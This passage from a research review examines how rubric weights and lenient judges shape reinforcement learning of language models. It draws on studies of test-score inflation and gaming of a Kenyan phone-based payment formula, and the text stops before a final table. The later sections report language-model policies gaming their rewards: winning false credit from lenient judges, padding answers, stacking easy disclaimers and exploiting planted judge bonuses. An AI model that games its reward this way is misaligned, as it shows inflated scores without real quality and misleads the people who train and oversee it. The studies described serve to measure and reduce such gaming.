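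People fake some questions more than others. *Potential Versus Actual Faking of a Biodata Form* compared 58 employees with 231 job applicants. Only eight items appeared to be fakable, and applicants seemed to fake just three of them. Business students rated those three as less objective, harder to verify and more relevant to the job than the rest.

### Teaching what the test covers

A school test covers only a sample of its subject, so teachers can raise scores by spending more time on the topics that usually appear on the test. Education researchers call this reallocation. Teachers can also raise scores by drilling details of the test's format, which researchers call coaching. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard handbook, lists both among the unintended consequences of judging schools by test scores, along with score inflation and cheating. Reallocation is a real-world case of the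 effort-cost model in which tasks compete, because teachers have limited time and spending more of it on tested topics leaves less for untested ones.

The Harvard researcher Daniel Koretz argued that this had happened under the No Child Left Behind law, which penalized American schools for missing targets on state tests. He said state scores had come to substantially overstate students' mastery of the material (Education Week, 2008). His example was Kentucky in the 1990s, where scores rose much faster on the state test than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of similar skills with low stakes for schools.

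reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, made the same comparison across the country, using reading and mathematics tests in grades 4 and 8 from 2009 to 2024. They left out periods in which a state had changed its test, and the years around the pandemic. On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in every two-year period. Two earlier studies had put the gap at 0.08, one in 26 states from 2003 to 2005 and the other in four states in the 1990s. If a gap of 0.05 kept accumulating for ten years, it would reach a quarter of a standard deviation.

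States with larger gains on their own tests tended to have larger gains on NAEP as well, even though the state tests overstated the average gain. Reardon and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for sampling error, the two trends correlated about 0.47 across states since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015. Allowing for further errors in the state trends raises the estimate to between 0.6 and 0.9.

NAEP gives this research an outcome measured independently of the score that schools were trying to raise. But its content does not exactly match that of any state test, so some of the gap may reflect real learning that NAEP does not measure. The gap also does not distinguish reallocation from cheating. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of the score-inflation literature, objects that researchers blame teaching to the test on thin evidence and dismiss deliberate cheating by educators. It criticizes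 an influential 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues, which identified neither the school district nor the tests. The national comparison makes the gap itself harder to dismiss, but its cause is still disputed.

### Paying people by a published formula

Unlike these studies, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) changed the weights and observed how people responded, in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and other phone use, much as digital lenders in Kenya do to decide who gets a loan. In control weeks, the app paid everyone the same amount. In other weeks, it paid each participant for one behavior at a random rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

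People changed their behavior in response to the weights, but some behaviors changed much more than others. An extra cent per text raised the number of texts a person sent in a week by about 25, while an extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. The first estimate has a standard error of 16, so the ratio between the two is uncertain, but a joint test rules out that people ignored the payments. The response was roughly proportional to the payment, except that people reacted less to deductions.

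Paying for one behavior had few detectable effects on the others. Of the estimated side effects, 3.6% were significantly positive and 1.8% significantly negative, about as many as chance would produce. Behaviors that are correlated in ordinary phone use do not necessarily increase together when someone pays for one of them, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate side effects.

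In the last stage, the app paid people according to its prediction of a characteristic such as income or intelligence. Some participants knew only what the app was trying to predict. Others also saw the formula in plain language and could try different amounts of phone use in a calculator. The online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) gives an example of a formula: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

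The researchers chose the weights in two ways. The standard rule was the regression that best predicted the characteristic from behavior in control weeks. The robust rule was the one they expected to predict best after people had responded to it. To find it, they used their estimates, from the single-behavior weeks, of how hard each behavior was to change. For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 shillings per outgoing call and 0.065 per incoming text, and deducted 0.395 per text sent. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder for people to change.

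The table gives the typical payment error in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics. An error is the difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's actual characteristic.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no incentive | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentive, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentive, formula published | 4.64 | 4.13 |

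In control weeks, the two rules were almost equally accurate, as expected from the flat maximum effect. Once people knew the formulas, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gain was 5% and could easily be due to chance. Publishing the standard formula raised its error by 23%, while publishing the robust formula instead gave an error only 9.3% above that of the unpublished standard formula. This is direct evidence that two rules can look interchangeable on fixed data but perform differently under optimization pressure. However, the rules also used some different cues, so not all of the gain came from reweighting.

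The damage was also smaller than the researchers' model had predicted. The published standard rule's error was $4.64, compared with a predicted $7.78.

Björkegren and colleagues measured most of the characteristics separately from phone use, so they could tell whether the score still tracked the outcome. But making more calls does not raise a person's income, so every response to the income formula was gaming. A policy, by contrast, can sometimes meet a rubric item by improving its answer. The cues were also weak from the start, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. The study's measure of error also counts a uniform rise in payments as a mistake, even though it would leave the ranking of people unchanged.

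### Why differences in gaming matter

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the work, that a rule can predict as well as before if everyone games it to the same degree. Gaming harms prediction when some people do it more than others. In Kenya, participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th.

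Differences in people's ability to game a score can strengthen or weaken the correlation between two cues. Suppose two behaviors each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate 0.5, and the ability to game is unrelated to either. If each person raises both behaviors by the same amount, and that amount has a standard deviation of 1 across people, the correlation rises to 0.75. This case resembles applicants who exaggerate on every scale. If people can raise only the first behavior, and the increases have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation falls to 0.16. This resembles a rubric with one easily gamed item that only some answers exploit.

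One remedy is to drop the most easily gamed cues. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, this reduced gaming but also discarded useful information, and accuracy sometimes fell. Another is to refit the weights whenever behavior changes. In the same simulations, refitting came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. In a separate invented example, the weights never settled, because the weight on the easily gamed cue kept swinging between high and low.

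The robust rule needs an estimate of how easily people can change each behavior, and rubric writers would usually have to guess. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, some of them researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The ease of change implied by their predictions correlated only 0.30 with the measured ease. Even so, according to the simulations in the 2026 appendix, a rule based on these guesses would achieve about four fifths of the possible improvement when predicting income. It would achieve none when predicting intelligence, though little improvement was possible there.

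### Hidden and random weights

Secrecy worked well in Kenya. The hidden standard rule had an error of $3.78, slightly above the $3.66 of control weeks. When participants did not know the formula, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when they did. But the researchers had deliberately limited what participants could learn from earlier weeks, whereas real borrowers can experiment. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, worked out the formula and took $30,000 in a day. A policy in training can similarly try thousands of answers and learn how each one scores.

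Randomness could deter gaming even among people who know the rules. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, discuss the *U.S. News* ranking of law schools. *U.S. News* published the weights: 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' employment and 15% for resources. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates.

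In one model, an employer wants balanced work on two tasks. One kind of worker finds the first task easier, and the other kind finds the second easier. Under a published formula with equal weights, a worker does only the easier task. The employer could correct this by paying more for the harder one, but only the worker knows which that is. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear formulas offered to workers can get both kinds to do both tasks, because at least one kind would choose the formula meant for the other.

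The employer can instead announce that a coin toss, made after the work is done, will decide which task earns more. In the simplest case, the chosen task pays 1 per unit and the other pays nothing. If the harder task takes 10% more effort per unit, a worker who could produce 10 units of the easier task could use the same effort to produce 4.76 units of each. Doing only the easier task earns either 10 or nothing, an average of 5. Splitting the effort earns 4.76 for certain. A sufficiently cautious worker accepts the 0.24 lower average and does both tasks.

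A cautious worker demands higher pay for taking on the risk of a coin toss. Ederer and colleagues show that a published formula is better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker is not cautious enough to do both tasks, or if the employer has little need for balance. The coin toss is better when workers only slightly prefer one task, when they are very cautious and the employer can measure their performance with little noise, or when the noise in the two measurements is small or highly correlated. These results are theoretical and assume that pay is a weighted sum once the coin has landed.

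The argument is hard to apply to language models because it assumes that whoever is being scored is cautious. Standard training maximizes the average reward, so it doesn't teach a policy to prefer a certain 4.76 to an even chance of 10 or nothing, which averages 5. With additive aggregation, random weights therefore create nearly the same incentive as their average, apart from side effects such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Rubric Dropout omits rubric items at random during training, and if this improves answers, it must do so for some reason other than caution.

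## Which rubric items trained models satisfy and which they neglect

If a policy learns the cheap items and neglects the valuable ones, the correlations between them may weaken. But a score can rise without better answers for other reasons too. In the hemophilia case, any of these could happen:

- **Trade-off:** more answers call for help, but fewer give a dose.
- **False credit:** answers say only that the dose "depends on the patient", and the judge marks the dose item as met.
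- **Omission:** answers meet every item, but they are three times as long and contain mistakes that no item covers.

Strictly, only the trade-off decorrelates the items, because the model truly meets some and drops others. With false credit, the verdicts can stay as correlated as before, and omission harms qualities the rubric doesn't cover. The total score looks the same in all three cases, but other judges can tell them apart.

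| | Training judge | Stricter judge, same rubric | Judge without the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Some items rise, others fall | Same pattern | Depends on which items fell |
| False credit | Items rise | Items do not rise | No improvement |
| Omission | Items rise | Items rise | Quality falls |

### A lenient judge and a stricter panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made these comparisons in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics, and every weight was positive. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded saved answers with the same rubrics, but its grades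 were not used in training.

On the original model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave kept rising, but the panel's medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36.

Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the newly credited items, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Part of the rise may be noise, because once real progress slows, chance changes in the verdicts make up more of the new credits. But noise alone would not explain why the training judge's score kept rising after the panel's had stopped.

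Results on HealthBench, which uses different rubrics and a different judge, were similar. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by the end of training. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B ended at 0.316.

In 33% of the 53,447 false credits, the item required two things and the answer had only one. In 21%, the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic, and in 18% it accepted a claim that the answer never stated. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policies therefore seem to have written more of the kind of answer that judges already misread, rather than found a special trick.

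### Credit that survives deletion

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of such a misreading. A patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One rubric item requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the item as met.

Fan and Yoon tested how much the judge's verdicts depend on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. One version kept the generic statements but removed everything that could satisfy the item, and the other kept the required content but removed the generic statements. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

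| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content made GPT-4o-mini withdraw credit only 11 percentage points more often than removing generic statements did. The test probably overstates how poorly the judges grade good answers, because it started from answers the judge had already credited, and some of those presumably had no required content to delete.

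A single false credit can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The second is above the average of 0.475, so GRPO makes it more likely. If 0.1 of its score was false credit, its correct score is 0.4, which is below the corrected average of 0.45, so GRPO should have made it less likely.

Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with each of these judges. The training reward rose, but scores from a panel of stronger judges fell. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a plateau rather than a decline. Each setup had only one training run, so the difference between the studies may be due to chance.

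Like a halo effect, false credit can make the choice of weights seem to matter less than it does, because a cautious, general answer may earn credit on many items at once.

### What the rubric leaves out

Training under a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still produced a medical policy that did worse than the original model when judged without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare the two on 432 questions, with and without the rubric, and there were no ties in either case. The majority preferred the trained policy on 373 questions when the panel used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 355 when it did not.

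The judges without the rubric also rated five qualities and gave an overall score, each from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues favor the explanation that rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. They classified 12,956 items from 500 medical rubrics. Items that reward the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a stylistic feature had 90.2% of the weight, while items that reward the absence of something bad, such as a false claim or an invented detail, had 8.6%. A longer answer has more chances to include a listed fact and loses almost nothing for padding. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training.

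However, the instructions to the judges without the rubric favored short answers. The conciseness and relevance criteria both penalize padding, and the prompt said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Factual correctness is scored by the number of errors. An answer with one or two gets a 5, and an answer with three or four gets a 3, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate gets a lower rating. This may explain much of the lower ratings. When a policy's answers to a prompt met more presence items, they also tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of .20), but not a larger share of incorrect claims (−.01). A patient may still be worse off with five wrong statements than with two, but no physicians compared the answers.

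On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24, from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects there to the better balance of HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on absence items. That balance cannot have affected how the policy writes, because the policy never trained on those rubrics.

Changing the weights only affects items already in the rubrics, but these did include some about errors and invented details. Giving those items more than 8.6% of the weight might have helped. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested this experiment but did not run it.

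### Which kinds of item gained

The next table breaks down the same comparison by kind of rubric item. The last column gives the factor by which training multiplied the odds of meeting an item, calculated from the previous two columns.

| Kind of item | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained policy | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 4.4 |
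| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 2.6 |
| List of things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 2.2 |
| Specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 1.9 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 1.3 |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 1.1 |
| Something the answer must not do | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | 0.8 |

Under the KL-penalty model for independent items, equal weights would multiply the odds of satisfying each item by about the same factor. The actual factors range from 0.8 to 4.4. Disclaimer items gained most, supplying about 22% of the total gain with 8.4% of the weight. One sentence can satisfy most of them, which matches the concern that training favors items that are easy to satisfy. Items that require specific statements, and so knowledge of the right fact, gained much less per item.

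Still, the policy improved on most of the harder items, though by less than on the easy ones. Specific statements supplied about 45% of the total gain, and prohibitions were the only kind of item that clearly declined, by 6 points. Easy items can be valuable, like the call for help in the hemophilia case, but judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers slightly less safe, which suggests the disclaimers did little good here.

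When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the prompt, the original model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions, about twice the highest score from training with GPT-4o-mini. One answer can therefore satisfy most of a rubric, so conflict between the items does not explain why the policy met so few of them. A policy that cannot see the rubric has to guess what it lists, and disclaimers are easier to guess than facts about plasma volume in pregnancy.

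In other experiments, models also learned easy items first, but the easy items were not always the same. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a short run in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained most on style, phrasing and format, while some content and factual items remained unmet. In the medical study, style items gained little, perhaps because the original model already met more than half of them and longer answers are harder to keep clear. *COPO* (2025) describes a more extreme case in mathematics, where the model received one reward for format and another for the correct answer. It quickly learned the format and neglected the reasoning, until all the answers in a group earned the same reward and learning stopped.

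Two later papers attribute the problem to the fixed weighted sum. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this sum steers training toward easier or more frequent rewards, even when every reward is meaningful. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a policy can satisfy easy items instead of the one that matters. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits items to keep a policy from relying on any one of them.

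### Planted shortcuts

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses deliberately planted biases. Its system, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer has a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a particular layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with one feature per run, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

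Wang and colleagues treat the bonus as a flaw in the judge, but it also works like an extra rubric item with a large weight and no value. The policy does produce the feature, so if it neglects the real items as a result, that is a trade-off. The policy exploited the feature in six of the eight runs. In the other two (blessings on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench), the feature was probably too rare in the policy's answers for training to reinforce it.

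Training without a planted feature raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and 43.2 with a bonus for blessings, but fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. An answer can be both good and self-congratulatory, so a perfectly optimized policy could have kept its quality. The bonus probably outweighed smaller differences between the answers in a group, so the policy learned less from the real rubric items.

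Some features took much longer to exploit than others. Wang and colleagues defined the start of exploitation as the step when the bonus had clearly inflated the score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also measured how the feature related to real success during the first 60 steps, where success meant a rubric score above 0.5 without the bonus. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

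| Planted feature | Dataset | Odds ratio with success | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | HealthBench | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Layout | VerInstruct | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The policy exploited features sooner when they were not correlated with failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers good. If so, the positive correlations that make weights unimportant for ranking stored answers also help a policy find shortcuts. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how often each feature appeared at the start of training.

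Features with lower odds ratios took longer to exploit whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The layout on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers at every bonus size. Wang and colleagues attribute this slow pace to the difficulty of producing the layout. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which may cancel much of the effect of a larger bonus.

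### Correlations between items

No published study appears to compare the correlations between rubric items before and after training. How often answers meet each kind of item is an imperfect substitute. If a share $p$ of answers meets one item and a smaller share $q$ meets another, the correlation between them cannot exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

At the average rates in the medical study, the ceiling on the correlation between a disclaimer and a specific statement falls from 0.88 before training to 0.58 after it. A large enough gap in how often two items are met therefore forces their correlation down, but only if the correlation started above the new ceiling.

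*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to mark 48 answers to each prompt and measured how the rubric items' scores correlated across those answers. The average correlation was 0.04 for medical rubrics from RubricHub and between 0.09 and 0.12 for three other collections. By contrast, *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between five rubric items, averaging about 0.60, across 210 finished attempts.

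The items, judges and comparisons all differ. The consulting study pooled the work of several AI agents, and an agent that does well on one item usually does well on others. GRPO compares answers by one policy to one prompt, which removes that source of correlation between items. Correlations across a benchmark can therefore make weights look much less important than they are in training.

The table shows what different average correlations would mean for a rubric of eleven items that vary equally and have weights from 11 down to 1.

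| Average correlation between items | Ranked and equal weights | Ranked and reversed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| −0.05 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

With the correlations Yazdani and colleagues measured, moderate changes to the weights still make little difference to the ranking, mostly because all the weights are positive. Putting the weights in the wrong order changes the ranking considerably. There is little correlation left for training to remove, but a drop from 0.04 to −0.05 would make the ranking much more sensitive to the weights.

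Yazdani and colleagues also randomly split each rubric in half and compared how the two halves ranked answers during training. Kendall's tau was between 0.12 and 0.27, so an answer's rank on one half only weakly predicts its rank on the other. They report only one figure per dataset. Comparing early and late training steps would come closer to showing whether the flat maximum effect survives optimization. Developers who train on rubrics already have the verdicts needed for this comparison.

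Such a comparison would have to deal with items that stop varying. In groups of eight answers, between 52% and 81% of items got the same verdict on all eight, and a correlation can't be computed for an item that never varies. *RARE* (2026) finds that as training continues, more of a rubric's original items get full credit in all eight answers. Correlations measured late in training would therefore cover fewer and harder items.

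In the medical study, as a policy's answers to a prompt grew longer during training, they met more of the items calling for disclaimers (a correlation of .42) and for specific statements (.37), but no more absence items (−.01). Length thus seems to have helped answers meet both the easy and the valuable presence items, which is some evidence against a simple trade-off between them. However, these correlations track changes over training, not differences between answers written at the same step.

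Even a stable correlation would not show that improving one item improves another. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5.6-Terra edit its own answers to 105 HealthBench questions. The model changed each answer as little as possible to make it pass every item of a machine-written rubric. The researchers then counted how many physician-written items went from failed to passed.

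Scores on the model-written and physician-written rubrics correlated moderately across finished answers. But editing answers to pass Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics did not raise their scores on the physicians' rubrics, and editing them to pass Opus 5's rubrics raised those scores only slightly. Editing answers to fail one kind of rubric substantially lowered their scores on the other. The two kinds seem to overlap mainly in what they count as bad, so a policy that adds whatever one rubric lists may gain little on the other. The answers came from a strong model, so the physicians' items it had missed may have been unusually unlikely to be met by edits aimed at a different rubric. The experiment compares whole rubrics and uses edits in place of training, but it is the most direct evidence so far that scores can correlate across finished answers without improving together.

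## Training experiments that change only the weights

Researchers were studying wrongly weighted rewards before anyone trained on rubrics. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, tested flawed rewards in four simulated environments, including a traffic-control task. One kind of flaw, which the paper calls misweighting, gives the right terms the wrong relative importance. For example, a traffic reward might count commuting time correctly but penalize hard acceleration too little. Across the kinds of flaw, more capable agents often earned a higher training reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones, and in some cases behavior changed abruptly as capability grew. The study mainly compared agents of different capability, whereas several groups have since kept the model fixed and varied the weights of a rubric.

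### Two experiments that found little difference

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The rubrics came from o3-mini. The model scored 37.2% when trained with the rubric items' importance labels and 38.8% when trained without them. Leaving out the pitfall items made no difference, while keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%.

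The 1.6-point difference between the first two policies may be chance. Elsewhere in the paper, a policy trained with the same kind of rubric scored 35.9% on the same test, 1.3 points below the policy in this comparison that appears to have been trained the same way. The labels also changed the reward very little. If the rubrics had the same mix of labels as the paper's larger medical dataset, the standard deviation of their weights was 36% of the mean. The weighted and unweighted rewards would then have a correlation of 0.94 if the items were uncorrelated and had equal variance, and a higher one if the items were positively correlated.

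It is also unclear whether the labels acted as weights in a sum. In the method that did best in the main experiments, the judge reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 10, so the labels may or may not affect the rating. Gunjal and colleagues do not specify whether they used that method here.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of weighting rubrics for training AI agents that use tools such as web search and file management. The rubrics have four parts: whether the agent chooses safe tools, passes them safe inputs, replies safely and helps the user. In one version, a language model chose the four weights separately for each task, and in the other, the weights were fixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash with GRPO on 2,353 tasks.

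The fixed weights gave average safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher across four benchmarks. On a test of ordinary tool use, their scores ranged from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher. Neither version used equal weights, so this compares two deliberately chosen weightings that may have been similar.

Setting a weight to zero had a much larger effect. For Qwen3-8B, dropping the part about safe replies lowered the safety score from 84.1 to 72.1, and dropping the part about tool choice lowered it to 78.4. Dropping the part about safe inputs raised safety to 90.3 but cut the tool-use score from 79.5 to 75.7. The parts therefore conflicted, which makes the small effect of moderate reweighting more informative. A lenient judge is unlikely to have hidden a difference, because ordinary code checked every kind of item except refusals.

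### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, found a larger effect. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, has GPT-4.1 compare two rubric items at a time and pick the one that should carry more weight for the given prompt, because a language model tends to be inconsistent when asked for a whole list of numbers. Each pair is presented in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. A rubric of eleven items takes 110 questions.

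The answers fill a matrix $A$. If item $i$ beats item $j$, then $a_{ij}$ is a fixed ratio $\alpha$ above 1 and $a_{ji}$ is $1/\alpha$. If neither wins, both entries are 1. The weights are the solution of

$$Aw=\lambda w$$

with the largest possible $\lambda$, which makes them the matrix's first eigenvector. Suppose $\alpha=2$, and the first of three items beats the other two while the second beats the third. The direct comparison makes the first item worth twice the third, but going through the second makes it worth four times as much. The eigenvector compromises with weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, a ratio of 2.5. When the comparisons conflict too much, GPT-4.1 sees its earlier answers and reasons and judges every pair again. (Davis-Stober and colleagues' rule also uses a first eigenvector, but of the correlations among cues, with no judgment of importance.)

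GPT-4.1 is instructed to rank items tied to an explicit request in the prompt above items about general quality, and to give less weight to duplicate or vague items. The method therefore accounts for overlap between items as well as their importance.

Yang and colleagues first used the weights to rank finished answers in six collections of pairs, keeping the rubrics and verdicts the same. On RubricBench, accuracy rose from 77.1% with equal weights to 79.5%. Gains on the other collections ranged from 1.3 points on difficult chat questions to 4.2 on instructions with precise constraints. Asking GPT-4.1 for all the weights at once changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 points. The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each collection, which may overstate their method's advantage, but every value they tried from 2 upward beat the strongest alternative on average across the four collections where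 they compared values.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the correlation-adjusted weights from Recursive Rubric Decomposition gained only 1.0 point over equal weights on JudgeBench, compared with 3.3 points in the original study with GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues give half credit for a tie, whereas the original study seems to have counted ties as errors. The smaller gain with half credit supports the suspicion that ties caused part of the original gain, although the rubrics and judges also differed.

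Yang and colleagues trained on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini judged the items. The table shows the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent and adjusted for length. In this benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a fixed reference answer.

| Model | Untrained | Equal weights | Averaged direct weights | Correlation-adjusted weights | Pairwise weights |
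|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 46.4 |

"Averaged direct weights" means that GPT-4.1 weighted the whole list several times and the researchers took the average. On this measure and four others, pairwise weights beat equal weights by 1.0 to 4.6 points in all fifteen comparisons. These comparisons involve only three pairs of policies, and Yang and colleagues do not report repeating any training runs, so the results are weaker evidence than fifteen independent comparisons would be.

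GPT-4.1 also both chose the weights and judged the final answers, so its biases could have produced some of the gain. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the correlation-adjusted weights, which use only the verdicts, also beat equal weights for all three models in the table.

### Putting ranking and training on one scale

The gains from ranking and training are similar in percentage points, but they are measured from different baselines. Ranking accuracy starts at 50%, because guessing puts half of all pairs in the right order, while win rate starts at whatever the untrained model achieved. Yang and colleagues report improvements relative to the untrained model, which for Qwen2.5-3B are 40.9% with pairwise weights and 14.1% with equal weights. Those percentages are large partly because the untrained model rarely wins.

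A correlation with quality makes the comparison easier. If score and quality are normally distributed and correlate $\rho$, the share of pairs in the right order is

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 77.1% corresponds to a correlation of 0.75, and 79.5% to 0.80. In the KL-penalty model with normal scores, the gain in true value at a given distance from the starting model is proportional to this correlation, so the pairwise weights should make the training gain about 6% larger. The same calculation for the other five collections gives increases of 3% to 34%.

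In the table above, the gain was actually 2.0 to 2.9 times as large. Across all fifteen comparisons, the ratio ranges from 1.2 to 4.1, with a median of 2.1. The mismatch is even greater with GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used in training, because with its verdicts the pairwise weights changed ranking accuracy by only −0.3 to +1.8 points.

At face value, the weights mattered far more for training than we would expect from ranking accuracy. Chance could explain some of this. Equal weights improved the smallest model by only 2.4 points, so a chance difference of a point or two would change the ratio a lot. The policies may also have moved different distances from the starting model, since the researchers fixed the strength of the KL penalty rather than the distance. Equal weights also produce more ties, which leave the policy with less to learn from.

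Benchmarks and GRPO also compare different answers. Each benchmark pair contains one answer that people or a correctness check marked as better. GRPO compares answers from a single policy, and the choice of weights can change their ranking more than in a benchmark pair.

### Leaving out items at random

*Rubric Dropout* reports a larger set of runs that set a random share of the weights to zero at each training step. All answers in a group are scored with the same reduced rubric, which always keeps at least three items. Each step draws a new selection, so the average weights stay in the same proportions over time.

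The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used different rubrics to grade the models' answers to questions from HealthBench's hard portion for medicine and the research questions in ResearchQA for science. When the 8B model was trained on full medical rubrics, Claude's score for its answers rose to 31.2% around step 240, then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score on the same questions kept rising, to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

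The next table gives the stronger judge's average score from step 400 to step 600.

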